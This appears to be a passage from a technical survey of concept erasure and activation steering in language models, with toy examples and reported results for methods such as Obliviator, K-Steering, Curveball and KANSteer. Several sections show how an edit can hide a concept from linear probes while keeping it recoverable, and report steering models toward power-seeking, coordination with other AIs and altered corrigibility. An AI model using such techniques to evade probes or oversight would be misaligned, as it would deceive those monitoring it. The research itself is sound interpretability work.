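Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham start from the idea that an edited activation has lost nothing but the concept if adding the concept back recovers the original. They train an encoder e, which turns the activation into a code e(h), and a decoder d, which tries to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. The loss is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h-d(e(h),Z)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(h),Z)$$

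The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises dependence between code and concept.

The theory assumes that the activation is an invertible function of two things, the concept Z and a remainder U that is independent of it. The theorem, stated for variables with discrete values, says that if the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly and the code is independent of the concept, then

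$$I(h;e(h)) = H(h\mid Z) = H(U)$$

By the argument above, a code independent of Z falls short of the limit on how much information about h can survive only by the uncertainty about h that remains once the code and the concept are both known. Perfect reconstruction makes that uncertainty zero, so the code reaches the limit. Independence alone hides the concept from probes, while reconstruction determines how much else the code keeps.

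Under these assumptions, every class is a relabelled copy of the same remainder, so all classes have the same list of probabilities. This is why a deterministic edit can reach the limit.

Invertibility is a strong assumption because it requires the activation to determine the concept with certainty. The tilted clouds violate it because they overlap. Gender in Bias in Bios comes close to meeting it, since probes score above 99%, but the toxicity labels may well not, since probes score 86.8% on them.

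A second result covers imperfect reconstruction. Suppose someone who knows the concept can recover U from the activation, and an error in the activation causes an error at most L times as large in U. If the mean squared reconstruction error is at most ε, the mean squared error in the recovered U is at most L²ε. If U has finitely many possible values at least Δ apart, choosing the nearest value is wrong with probability at most 4L²ε/Δ². For L = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 4%. These bounds limit the loss of useful information but not leakage, and the paper has no corresponding theorem for a code that is only nearly independent of the concept.

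Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on Bias in Bios at similar levels of gender accuracy. Obliviator's lower figure generally comes from training without profession labels, and its higher figure from training with them. The autoencoder never used these labels.

| Source of activations | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy, Obliviator (%) | Profession accuracy, autoencoder (%) |
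|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | about 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

These figures come from the best of five training runs, so a typical run may do worse. They are not directly comparable with the LEOPARD results because the two studies used different probes. The autoencoder still has a large advantage over Obliviator in every model. One likely reason is that HSIC depends on the kernel and on scale, so a high HSIC with the original activation does not guarantee that much information survives. Accurate reconstruction is a more direct check of how much information survives.

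### Using the decoder to change the concept

The decoder can also change a concept's value. To change a biography's gender, the researcher encodes its activation and decodes the result with the other gender label. In the four clusters, the encoder could keep x₁, and the decoder could rebuild x₂ by multiplying x₁ by +1 if the concept is present or −1 if it is absent. Encoding (1, 1) and decoding the result with the concept absent then gives (1, −1).

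But the encoder could also keep x₂, which would turn (1, 1) into (−1, 1). Both solutions reconstruct perfectly and give a code independent of the concept. The theorem that conversion preserves the true remainder therefore needs the further assumption that no rearrangement of the remainder's values leaves its distribution unchanged. Simai and colleagues call this assumption mild. It holds for a discrete variable whose values all have different probabilities, but every continuous distribution allows such rearrangements. A bell curve centered on zero, for instance, stays the same if every value is swapped with its negative. For real activations, the network's architecture and training must therefore determine which solution results.

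In all three models tested, a gender classifier trained on unedited activations assigned at least 99.4% of converted activations to the target gender. But replacing Qwen's final-layer activation with the converted one at every step of text generation raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model, from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the activations without changing the concept caused similar damage, so the problem was the reconstruction.

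They solved this by adding only the difference between two decoded versions to the original activation:

$$h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h),z') - d(e(h),z)\big]$$

Here z is the old concept value, z′ the new one and β the strength. Much of the reconstruction error cancels in the subtraction. At β = 1, the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. Matching means and covariances did nearly as well, with a toxicity of 0.078, a perplexity of 3.94 and a similar loss of topic.

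### Does training reach independence?

The theorem applies to a code that is exactly independent of the concept across the whole population. Training only lowers an estimate of HSIC computed from samples, and it may stop before reaching the minimum. Simai and colleagues checked for remaining dependence on two sets of tweets whose dialect labels serve as a proxy for race. They compared the HSIC of held-out codes with the values obtained after shuffling the labels, which destroys any real dependence.

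With samples of 1,000 tweets, this test never rejected independence in 20 attempts on either data set. With samples of 5,000, it rejected independence 13 times out of 20 on one data set and 10 times out of 20 on the other. If the codes were independent, we would expect about one rejection in 20. The test always rejected independence for unedited activations, and the eraser had reduced HSIC at least 67-fold. So the remaining dependence was weak, but the theorem's condition did not hold.

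Failed probes are even weaker evidence. While developing Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues found an edit after which neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine, a type of kernel classifier, predicted it from the same activations with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The edit had left the information in place, and the networks had failed at first because they were hard to train.

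Probes also missed information in the Qwen experiment. After the edit that matched means and covariances, they detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. That edit is invertible, and when the researchers undid it before training the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Undoing an edit cannot add information, so the edited representations must have contained information about toxicity that the first probes did not find.

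Trying several kinds of probe helps. On one set of tweets, where guessing scores 50.1%, a neural network predicted the dialect label from the autoencoder's codes with 52.9% accuracy, while a vote among the nearest neighbours reached 57.3%. But no finite list of failed probes can establish that the codes are independent of the concept. For any limit on the degree of a polynomial probe, there is a concept on the corners of a cube with enough dimensions that every probe within the limit misses, but one of slightly higher degree detects. A statistical test can also reject independence but not confirm it.

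Akbari and colleagues suggest also checking the probe's accuracy on its own training data. If a flexible network cannot memorise the labels, the two labelled classes must overlap closely. With Obliviator, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance. This is stronger evidence than low accuracy on new data, though a more flexible probe could still memorise any finite sample of distinct points.

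### When the concept overlaps with useful information

The autoencoder's theory assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues relaxed this assumption by tying one of three hidden variables to the concept with increasing strength. Probes could not recover the concept from the code at any strength, and the code kept the other two variables almost perfectly. But as the tie strengthened, the code lost more information about the third variable, because keeping it would have revealed the concept.

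Akbari and colleagues measured the same loss on tweets labelled happy or sad. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English from 50% to 80% and gave sad tweets the opposite mix. They then ran Obliviator, without sentiment labels, until probes could predict the dialect with only 55% accuracy.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before (%) | Sentiment accuracy after (%) | Ceiling for any perfect eraser (%) |
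|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.5 | 100 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 69.6 | 90 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 62.8 | 80 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 57.8 | 70 |

The calculation for the last column assumes that the two sentiments are equally common and that the test tweets have the same mix of dialects. In the 80% case, 80% of tweets in one dialect are happy, compared with 20% in the other. A prediction that is independent of dialect must label the same share q of both groups as happy. It is wrong for at least |0.8 − q| of one group and |0.2 − q| of the other, an average of at least 30%. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70%, even if the eraser preserves everything else perfectly.

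Obliviator fell well below these ceilings, partly because the original activations never allowed much more than 75%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed sampling, which biases the estimate of how strongly dialect and activations depend on each other in the population. A representative sample would remove this bias, but the ceiling would remain wherever the correlation exists in the population itself.

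## Can adding a vector move a nonlinearly encoded concept?

Adding a vector can move a nonlinearly encoded concept, but the vector may need to be large, and adding it can move activations outside the region that real activations occupy. Unlike the erasers in the previous section, which could change each activation differently, additive steering makes the same change for every input, so it works badly when different inputs need different changes.

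### One vector for four clusters

In the four clusters, the concept is present when the coordinates have the same sign, so a quadratic probe with the score x₁x₂ detects it perfectly. Adding a vector (a, b) changes this score to

$$(x_1+a)(x_2+b) = x_1x_2 + (b\,x_1 + a\,x_2) + ab$$

The middle term is the first-order effect, which normally accounts for most of the change in score when the vector is short. Here it equals b − a at (1, −1) and a − b at (−1, 1), so any first-order increase at one of these clusters comes with an equal decrease at the other. The middle term averages zero over all four clusters, so the average score changes by ab. Halving the vector therefore cuts the average change to a quarter.

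The table shows what happens with a short vector and a long one. The concept counts as present when the score is above zero.

| Starting point | Concept | After adding (0.5, 0.5) | Score | After adding (2, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Present | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | (3, 3) | 9 |
| (−1, −1) | Present | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | Absent | (1.5, −0.5) | −0.75 | (3, 1) | 3 |
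| (−1, 1) | Absent | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.75 | (1, 3) | 3 |

The short vector doesn't change the probe's classification of any point, and it nearly removes the concept from (−1, −1). With the long vector, the probe detects the concept at every point, but the two clusters that lacked the concept move to (3, 1) and (1, 3), where there are no data. Neither the probe nor the network's later layers would have been trained on activations there, so the probe's high score is poor evidence that the network would behave as if the concept were present.

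A different vector would not solve this. To reach a cluster that has the concept, (1, −1) has to move by (0, 2) or (−2, 0), while (−1, 1) has to move by (0, −2) or (2, 0), so no single vector works for both. An edit that depends on the input can use (0, 2) for the first cluster and (0, −2) for the second.

Multiplying by a fixed matrix can make such an edit, although adding a fixed vector cannot. The matrix that maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁) moves both clusters without the concept onto clusters that have it, and leaves the other two where they were. The conditional autoencoder described earlier could learn the same linear edit.

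### What a small step guarantees

One guarantee still holds for a nonlinear probe if the edit can depend on the input. Let s be the probe's score and g its gradient at the activation h. Suppose the gradients of s at any two activations differ by at most L times the distance between those activations.

Now add a vector d. At a fraction t of the way along d, the gradient has changed by at most Lt‖d‖, so the score is rising at a rate of at least g·d − Lt‖d‖². Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

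$$s(h+d) \;\ge\; s(h) + g\cdot d - \tfrac{L}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2$$

For a step along the gradient, d = ηg, this becomes

$$s(h+\eta g) \;\ge\; s(h) + \eta\left(1-\tfrac{\eta L}{2}\right)\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The score therefore rises for every η between 0 and 2/L, unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed increase is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2L). *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for scores built from kernels, but it holds for any score with a finite L.

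In the four clusters, L is 1 and the gradient at (1, −1) is (−1, 1). A step of size η changes the score from −1 to −(1 − η)², which exactly matches the bound. At η = 1 the point reaches the origin, where the score is 0. At η = 2 it reaches (−1, 1), the other cluster without the concept, where the score is −1 again.

Raising the score does not always change the classification. No step along the gradient from (1, −1) gets the score above zero, and at the origin the gradient vanishes, so further steps do nothing. Real activations will rarely be so evenly balanced, but repeated steps can move them too far. If we start from (1.1, −0.9) and take steps with η = 0.1, the score passes zero after 12 steps, at (0.60, 0.03). After 24 steps the point is at (1.06, 0.91), close to a real cluster. After 36 steps it is at (3.11, 3.07), far beyond the cluster. The score rises at every step, so we can't tell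 from its increase when to stop.

The same inequality shows why a single fixed vector v lacks this assurance. Adding αv changes the score by about α(g·v) when α is small, so v must have a positive dot product with the gradient at every input to raise the score everywhere. With a linear probe, the gradient is the weight vector w at every input, so v = w works. L is also zero, so any positive α works. In the four clusters, the gradients are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). These add up to zero, so if v has a positive dot product with one of them, it must have a negative dot product with another.

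### How a nonlinear concept became linear

The Othello network once seemed to encode a concept nonlinearly. Li and colleagues found that, at the best layer, training the network reduced the error rate of linear probes for a disc's colour only from about 28% to 20%, while the error rate of neural-network probes fell from 26% to 1.7%. Their gradient edits worked even on boards that no legal game can produce, where they reduced the average number of errors in the predicted moves from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

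Less than a year later, Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", and both linear probes and additive edits worked. If m is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and t is +1 on odd turns and −1 on even turns, then a disc is black when the product mt is +1. Making a disc black therefore requires raising m on odd turns and lowering it on even turns, which no single vector can do. One vector can make a disc "mine" because that requires raising m on every turn.

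Some nonlinearity remains after the relabelling, because someone who wants a black disc still has to check whose turn it is before choosing which vector to add. But that is a single fact the researcher already knows, so they don't need to learn a nonlinear edit. Vector addition also did better in a new test, which was to make the network treat an occupied square as empty. It left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

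Other evidence suggests that the network itself uses ownership. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network alternates between playing black and white, which makes ownership the more natural description from its position in the game. Linear probes for ownership work even in a one-layer network. By 2025, when *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* appeared, researchers treated the linear representation of the board as established.

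Li and colleagues' measurements were right, but the concept looked nonlinear because of the labels they chose. Researchers who find a concept that only nonlinear probes can detect should therefore look for a second variable that reverses its meaning. They can check a candidate by splitting the data by that variable and calculating the difference in means, δ, for each part. For black discs, the δ from odd turns should point roughly opposite to the δ from even turns, so the two cancel when the data are pooled.

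This will not always work, because researchers may not think of the right variable and some concepts may have no simple relabelling. For instance, a concept that depends on the product of three coordinates stays nonlinear after a researcher accounts for only one of them.

### Following the gradient of a neural probe

When no relabelling is available, one option is to make the edit follow the nonlinear probe. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, developed a method called K-Steering to give text several styles at once, such as cautious and concise. It has three steps:

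1. Train a neural network with two hidden layers to recognise the style of a text from the activation at its last token.
2. For new activations, calculate the average score of the unwanted styles minus the average score of the wanted ones.
3. Move the activations along the gradient that reduces this difference, and repeat with smaller steps if necessary.

The guarantee above gives no safe step size for this probe because its hidden units are ReLUs, so its gradient jumps between regions and there is no finite L. A short enough step still raises the score at almost every activation, but how short it must be depends on how close the activation is to a jump. In Oozeer and colleagues' tests, repeated small steps generally improved steering, while large steps soon made the text incoherent.

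They compared K-Steering with adding the average of the difference-in-means vectors for the wanted styles. For each method, they used the largest strength at which a judge model still rated the text coherent. They measured how much each method raised the probability that a separate classifier at the network's last layer assigned to the wanted styles. K-Steering raised it more in 14 of 15 comparisons. For a single conversational tone in OLMo-2-7B, the increase was 0.37 with K-Steering and 0.11 with the vector. For three tones at once, the increases were 0.09 and 0.04.

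However, this classifier had the same architecture as the one that produced the edits, which may favour K-Steering. A language model also judged the text for the style combinations where the classifier had found the biggest differences. It chose K-Steering in 10 of 15 cases and the vectors in 5. The advantage disappeared when the researchers edited every layer at once. Across six pairs of debating styles, each method won twice and they tied twice.

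To remove a style, K-Steering uses a different edit, which reflects the activation through the plane perpendicular to the gradient g:

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{h\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\;g$$

This reflection exactly reverses the score of a linear probe without a constant term, but it can fail completely for a nonlinear probe. At (1, 1) in the four clusters, the gradient is also (1, 1), so the reflection moves the point to (−1, −1), where the concept is still present and the score is unchanged. In practice, the reflection did better than removing the difference in means for 6 of 10 debating styles, but for conversational tones, removing the difference in means did better five times and tied once.

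A later study, *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026), found a much clearer advantage for the simple vector. It tested both methods as baselines for its own method, on conversational tones and personality traits in three models. A judge model scored the sum of the difference-in-means vectors higher than K-Steering in 17 of 18 settings, and the two tied in the other.

Some of these results may be due more to tuning than to gradients. In Qwen-2.5-7B, K-Steering barely changed the style scores or the coherence, probably because the chosen strength was too small. But a small strength can't explain the results in Llama-3.2-3B. For a single tone, K-Steering raised the style score from 3.80 to 4.59 out of 10 and lowered coherence from 90 to 84 out of 100. The vector raised the style score to 5.75 and lowered coherence only to 88.

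### Steering in a kernel's feature space

*Curveball Steering* keeps the idea of adding a difference in means, but adds it to nonlinear features of the activation. It uses a polynomial kernel of degree two or three, whose features include products of coordinates, and works as follows:

1. Kernel principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training activations' features vary most, and describes each activation by its coordinates along them.
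2. The method calculates the difference between the class means in these coordinates and adds a multiple of it to the coordinates of a new activation.
3. It converts the result back into an activation, using an approximate inverse, and adds back whatever part of the original activation the coordinates had missed.

Because the conversion back is nonlinear, the same addition in step 2 produces a different change for each activation.

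In the four clusters, the features that vary are x₁, x₂ and their product, and the class means differ only in the product. The point (1, −1) has the features (1, −1, −1), and adding 2 to the product gives (1, −1, 1). No activation has these features. The features of the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally close to them, so the inverse has to return one of those clusters or a compromise between them. Kernelized erasure was also weakened because edited features may not match any activation.

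The researchers first tested Curveball on artificial data, with two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. On gently curved spheres, it did about as well as a fixed vector. On strongly curved ones, the fixed vector pushed points far off the surface, while Curveball kept them closer to it. Part of this difference may come from scale, because the researchers increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere's radius from 100 to 0.5 but kept the same range of steering strengths.

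They then compared the two methods on eight behaviours in each of two small language models. Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 cases, the vector did better in 5, and one was a tie. The sizes of the differences varied enormously:

| Behaviour | Measure | Llama-3.2-1B, vector | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, vector | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Rise in probability (%) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
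| Corrigibility | Rise in probability (%) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | Rise in judge's score (0–100) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | Rise in judge's score (0–100) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction from humans. Because the results reverse between models, it is hard to call any of these concepts nonlinear in general.

The paper suggests a possible way to predict which method will do better. For each activation, the researchers compared the length of Curveball's edit with the distance to a matching example of the target behaviour. For power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, where Curveball clearly did better in Llama, edits tended to be longer when the distance was greater, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, 0.00 for humour and 0.14 for rudeness. The pattern is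 plausible, but it comes from only eight concepts, and nobody has yet used it to choose a method in advance.

Abdullaev and colleagues avoid converting features back to activations by taking a gradient step on a score. The score is an activation's average similarity to examples with the concept minus its average similarity to examples without it. If the similarity is a dot product, the gradient is δ and the method reduces to additive steering. With a Gaussian kernel, the step moves the activation towards examples with the concept and away from those without it, giving more weight to nearby examples.

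On the four clusters with a bandwidth of 1, this score peaks at about (1.2, 1.2) and (−1.2, −1.2). Following it leads near a real cluster, whereas the score x₁x₂ rises without bound. A point that starts at exactly (1, −1) still gets stuck at the origin. The method usually takes one step, and the researchers tune its length by experiment, so the length is not guaranteed to satisfy the limit in their theorem.

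They compared it with additive steering and Curveball by giving Gemma-2-9B-it multiple-choice questions after an instruction that discouraged the behaviour. The figures are the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | No steering | Difference in means | Curveball | Gaussian kernel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 40.2 |
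| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 43.5 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 55.0 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 58.5 |

The kernel gradient did best on all four behaviours, though its lead on the first was less than one percentage point. The simple vector did much better than Curveball on two of the four and slightly worse on the others. Curveball's designers fitted it to large data sets, and Abdullaev and colleagues note that it may be at a disadvantage with fewer examples. On two further behaviours, survival instinct and sycophancy, no method moved the probability by more than about half a percentage point.

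A version that uses less compute by approximating the kernel with 64 examples raised the figure for corrigibility from 43.5 to 51.8, though it did slightly worse on hallucination and immediate rewards. Because this cruder score steered better on corrigibility, the advantage over δ probably does not depend on capturing the exact shape of the two classes.

### Following a curve between two endpoints

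In the four clusters, different inputs need different changes. A concept with many degrees, such as how curly someone's hair is, can be nonlinear in another way. Adding a vector can produce the highest degree, while adding part of that vector fails to produce the degrees in between. Suppose straight, wavy and curly hair correspond to the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) turns straight hair into curly hair, but adding half of it gives (1, 0), which is not wavy hair.

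In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) looked for such curves in FLUX.1, a family of image generators. For each concept they wrote prompts for five ordered stages, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated an image of each stage from the same random noise. The activations for the middle stages lay well away from the line between the first and the last.

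Their method, KANSteer, learns two functions. An encoder e turns an activation into a single number, its position along the concept, and a decoder γ turns that number into a point on a curve. Training makes differences between points on the curve match the observed differences between stages, and penalises positions that are in the wrong order. To steer by an amount α, the method moves along the curve and adds the resulting displacement:

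$$h' = h + \gamma\big(e(h)+\alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(h)\big)$$

Additive steering is the special case in which the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, so the displacement is αw for every input.

In the one-step version of FLUX.1-schnell, the curve did better than a fixed direction on every measure. The cosine similarity between the change in the image and the change in the description rose from 0.108 to 0.170, and a standard distance between the steered images and images generated directly from prompts fell from 47.9 to 28.6. The curve still did better when the researchers fitted both methods to only the first three stages and steered to all five.

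The simple vector did reach its target for human age, whose stages lie close to a line. For age, the vector and the curve differed mainly in how smoothly they passed through the stages in between. Still, at the middle stage in FLUX.1-dev, the vector changed the image more than three times as much as the curve did, measured by perceptual difference.

Curvature may not account for all of KANSteer's advantage. Its curve for hair was the most nonlinear, but a straight line still captured about 75% of the variation along it. The curve's predicted changes between stages had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the real changes, compared with only 0.20 for the fixed direction. A line that captures most of the curve should score much higher than 0.20, so a better vector might have closed much of the gap.

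## Can an edit satisfy the probe and leave the concept in place?

An edit can satisfy the probe and leave the concept in place, and the risk grows with the flexibility of the edit. Affine erasure leaves behind nonlinear traces of the concept that were already in the activations. A nonlinear edit can create new traces by re-encoding a linearly detectable concept in a form that linear probes can't detect.

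### Hiding a concept from linear probes

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, z and u. The first is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, so a linear probe detects the concept perfectly. The second is 1 or −1 equally often and has nothing to do with the concept. Now consider the edit

$$(z,\;u)\;\to\;(zu,\;u)$$

The two points with the concept, (1, 1) and (1, −1), move to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two points without it, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), move to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives the four clusters. Both class means are now at the origin, so no linear probe does better than a constant guess. But the edit has removed no information, because applying it a second time restores every original activation. A later layer can recover the concept with only two ReLU units.

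An affine edit can't satisfy a linear probe and leave the concept in place when the two classes have the same shape and differ only in their means, as in the tilted clouds. Any affine edit that makes the means equal also makes the distributions identical. In such cases, linear probes are a fair test of an affine edit but a very weak test of a nonlinear one.

Training can even favour hiding a concept over removing it. If an eraser is trained both to defeat linear probes and to preserve as much information as possible, the edit above gets the highest possible score on both objectives.

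### Crossing one probe's boundary

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, by following a classifier's gradient, to make the classifier give the wrong answer. An edit that follows a probe's gradient does the same to activations, so it may exploit the probe's mistakes instead of changing the concept.

For example, suppose an activation has 1,001 coordinates. The first is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, and the other 1,000 are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on limited data has a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and an accidental weight of 0.02 or −0.02 on each of the others. This probe is 94% accurate.

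An edit can change every coordinate by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the score. Changing the first coordinate adds ε to the score, and changing the noise coordinates adds 20ε in total. With ε = 0.095, the average score of examples without the concept rises from −1 to 1, and the probe classifies 94% of them as having it. But the first coordinate moves only from −1 to −0.905.

A second probe, trained on different data, would have different accidental weights. Its average score would rise only to about −0.9, so it would expose the failure. The limit on the edit also matters, because the shortest step in Euclidean distance with the same effect on the first probe would move the first coordinate to 0.43, which is a real change to the concept.

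### Judging an edit with separate probes

Canby and colleagues used such independent judges to test edits to BERT. They used 40% of their Wikipedia sentences to train the probes used for the edits, 40% to train the judges and 20% for testing. The edits targeted the number of the subject (singular or plural) and were meant to preserve the number of a nearby noun.

In ordinary text these two properties are correlated, so a probe for one may partly rely on the other. Canby and colleagues chose the judges' training sentences so that the two were independent, but left the correlation in the data for the edits, as it would be in most practical uses. They scored each edit in three ways:

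- **Completeness** is the average probability that the judge assigns to the new value, if the edit is meant to change singular to plural or the reverse. If the edit is meant to remove the property, the judge should be undecided, and completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability it assigns to "singular".
- **Selectivity** is 1 minus the shift in the judge's probabilities for the other property, as a share of the largest possible shift.
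- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness near zero, so its reliability is also near zero.

The comparison covers six methods. INLP repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects out its direction, and RLACE finds a subspace to remove by training an eraser against a linear probe. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation to the chosen side of each probe's decision boundary. The other three are adversarial attacks on a neural-network probe. FGSM takes a single gradient step, PGD takes 40 smaller ones, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

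| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, changes the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, changes the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

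Judge probes that the gradient edits had not been optimised against also detected the intended change, so the edits did more than exploit the quirks of one probe. Their weakness was that they damaged the representation of the other noun's number. They were still more reliable than AlterRep in the first nine layers. PGD and FGSM in layer 4 had the study's best balance of completeness and selectivity, so their reliability there must have been above the 0.83 that AlterRep reached in the final layer. No method was reliable in every layer.

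The low completeness of INLP and RLACE is harder to interpret. If the judge assigned "singular" a probability of 0.835 for every edited activation, its outputs would contain no information about the subject, yet completeness would be 0.33. The judges were trained only on unedited activations, and every English subject has grammatical number, so the training data contained no examples without it. Canby and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between training data and edited activations may explain the low scores.

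Testing for guardedness avoids this problem because it uses new probes, trained on the edited activations, to check whether the concept can still be recovered. But a frozen network doesn't adapt to the edit, so a probe trained before the edit may better approximate what the network can still use. An edit can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

Canby and colleagues also checked BERT's behaviour after edits to the final layer. Without an edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. At most edit strengths, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. The gradient edits could also do this, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they disturbed the other property even more.

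BERT is small by current standards, and subject–verb agreement is a simple task. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used the same three scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They argue that a probe's boundary may not match the one the model uses, so their method edits without a probe. It follows the gradient of the model's score for a word such as "are" minus its score for "is". They report higher reliability than earlier methods on both models.

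This avoids exploiting a probe's mistakes, but the edit may make "are" more likely by promoting the word itself, without changing what the model represents about the subject. A change in behaviour can therefore be as misleading as a change in a probe's score.

### Changing behaviour through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an edit can produce exactly the right behaviour by a route that the network doesn't normally use. They studied subspace activation patching, which runs a network on two inputs and copies part of one activation into the other. To patch from input A into input B along a unit vector v, a researcher replaces B's activation with

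$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Even if the output then changes as if the concept had changed, v may not be where the network represents the concept.

The toy network copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the output equals the third unit.

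Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1. Patching the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit encodes the input, and the patch uses this to activate the second unit. The third unit, which normally carries the signal, stays at 1.

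Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this and found no important role for the feed-forward block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues still searched that block for a direction that represents which name came first, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

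On new names and sentence templates, patching along the direction found by the search removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. But the block turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%. Patching the block's entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

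By contrast, editing along a direction in the residual stream after the same layer removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. Dropping the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore reduced this only to 127.5%.

### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the first result an interpretability illusion. Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They mainly objected that natural activations vary in many directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful representation can have a large component in those directions.

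They illustrate this with the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as the real pathway. Dropping the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears and the faithful direction looks like an illusion too.

That figure depends on the vector's length. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as Wu and colleagues note the original code does, the patch brings the output all the way to 5. Rescaling what remains of the illusory direction gives the same result, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one 20%. The test fails to identify the illusion in this toy network either way, so the objection holds, though not for quite the reason given.

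Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would count this as about a 50% effect on the log-odds, although the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the log-odds by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

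Another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments gives stronger evidence of an illusion. They replaced the block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, whose effect was even larger. Random weights can't have learned anything about names, so the search must be able to build a pathway that training did not.

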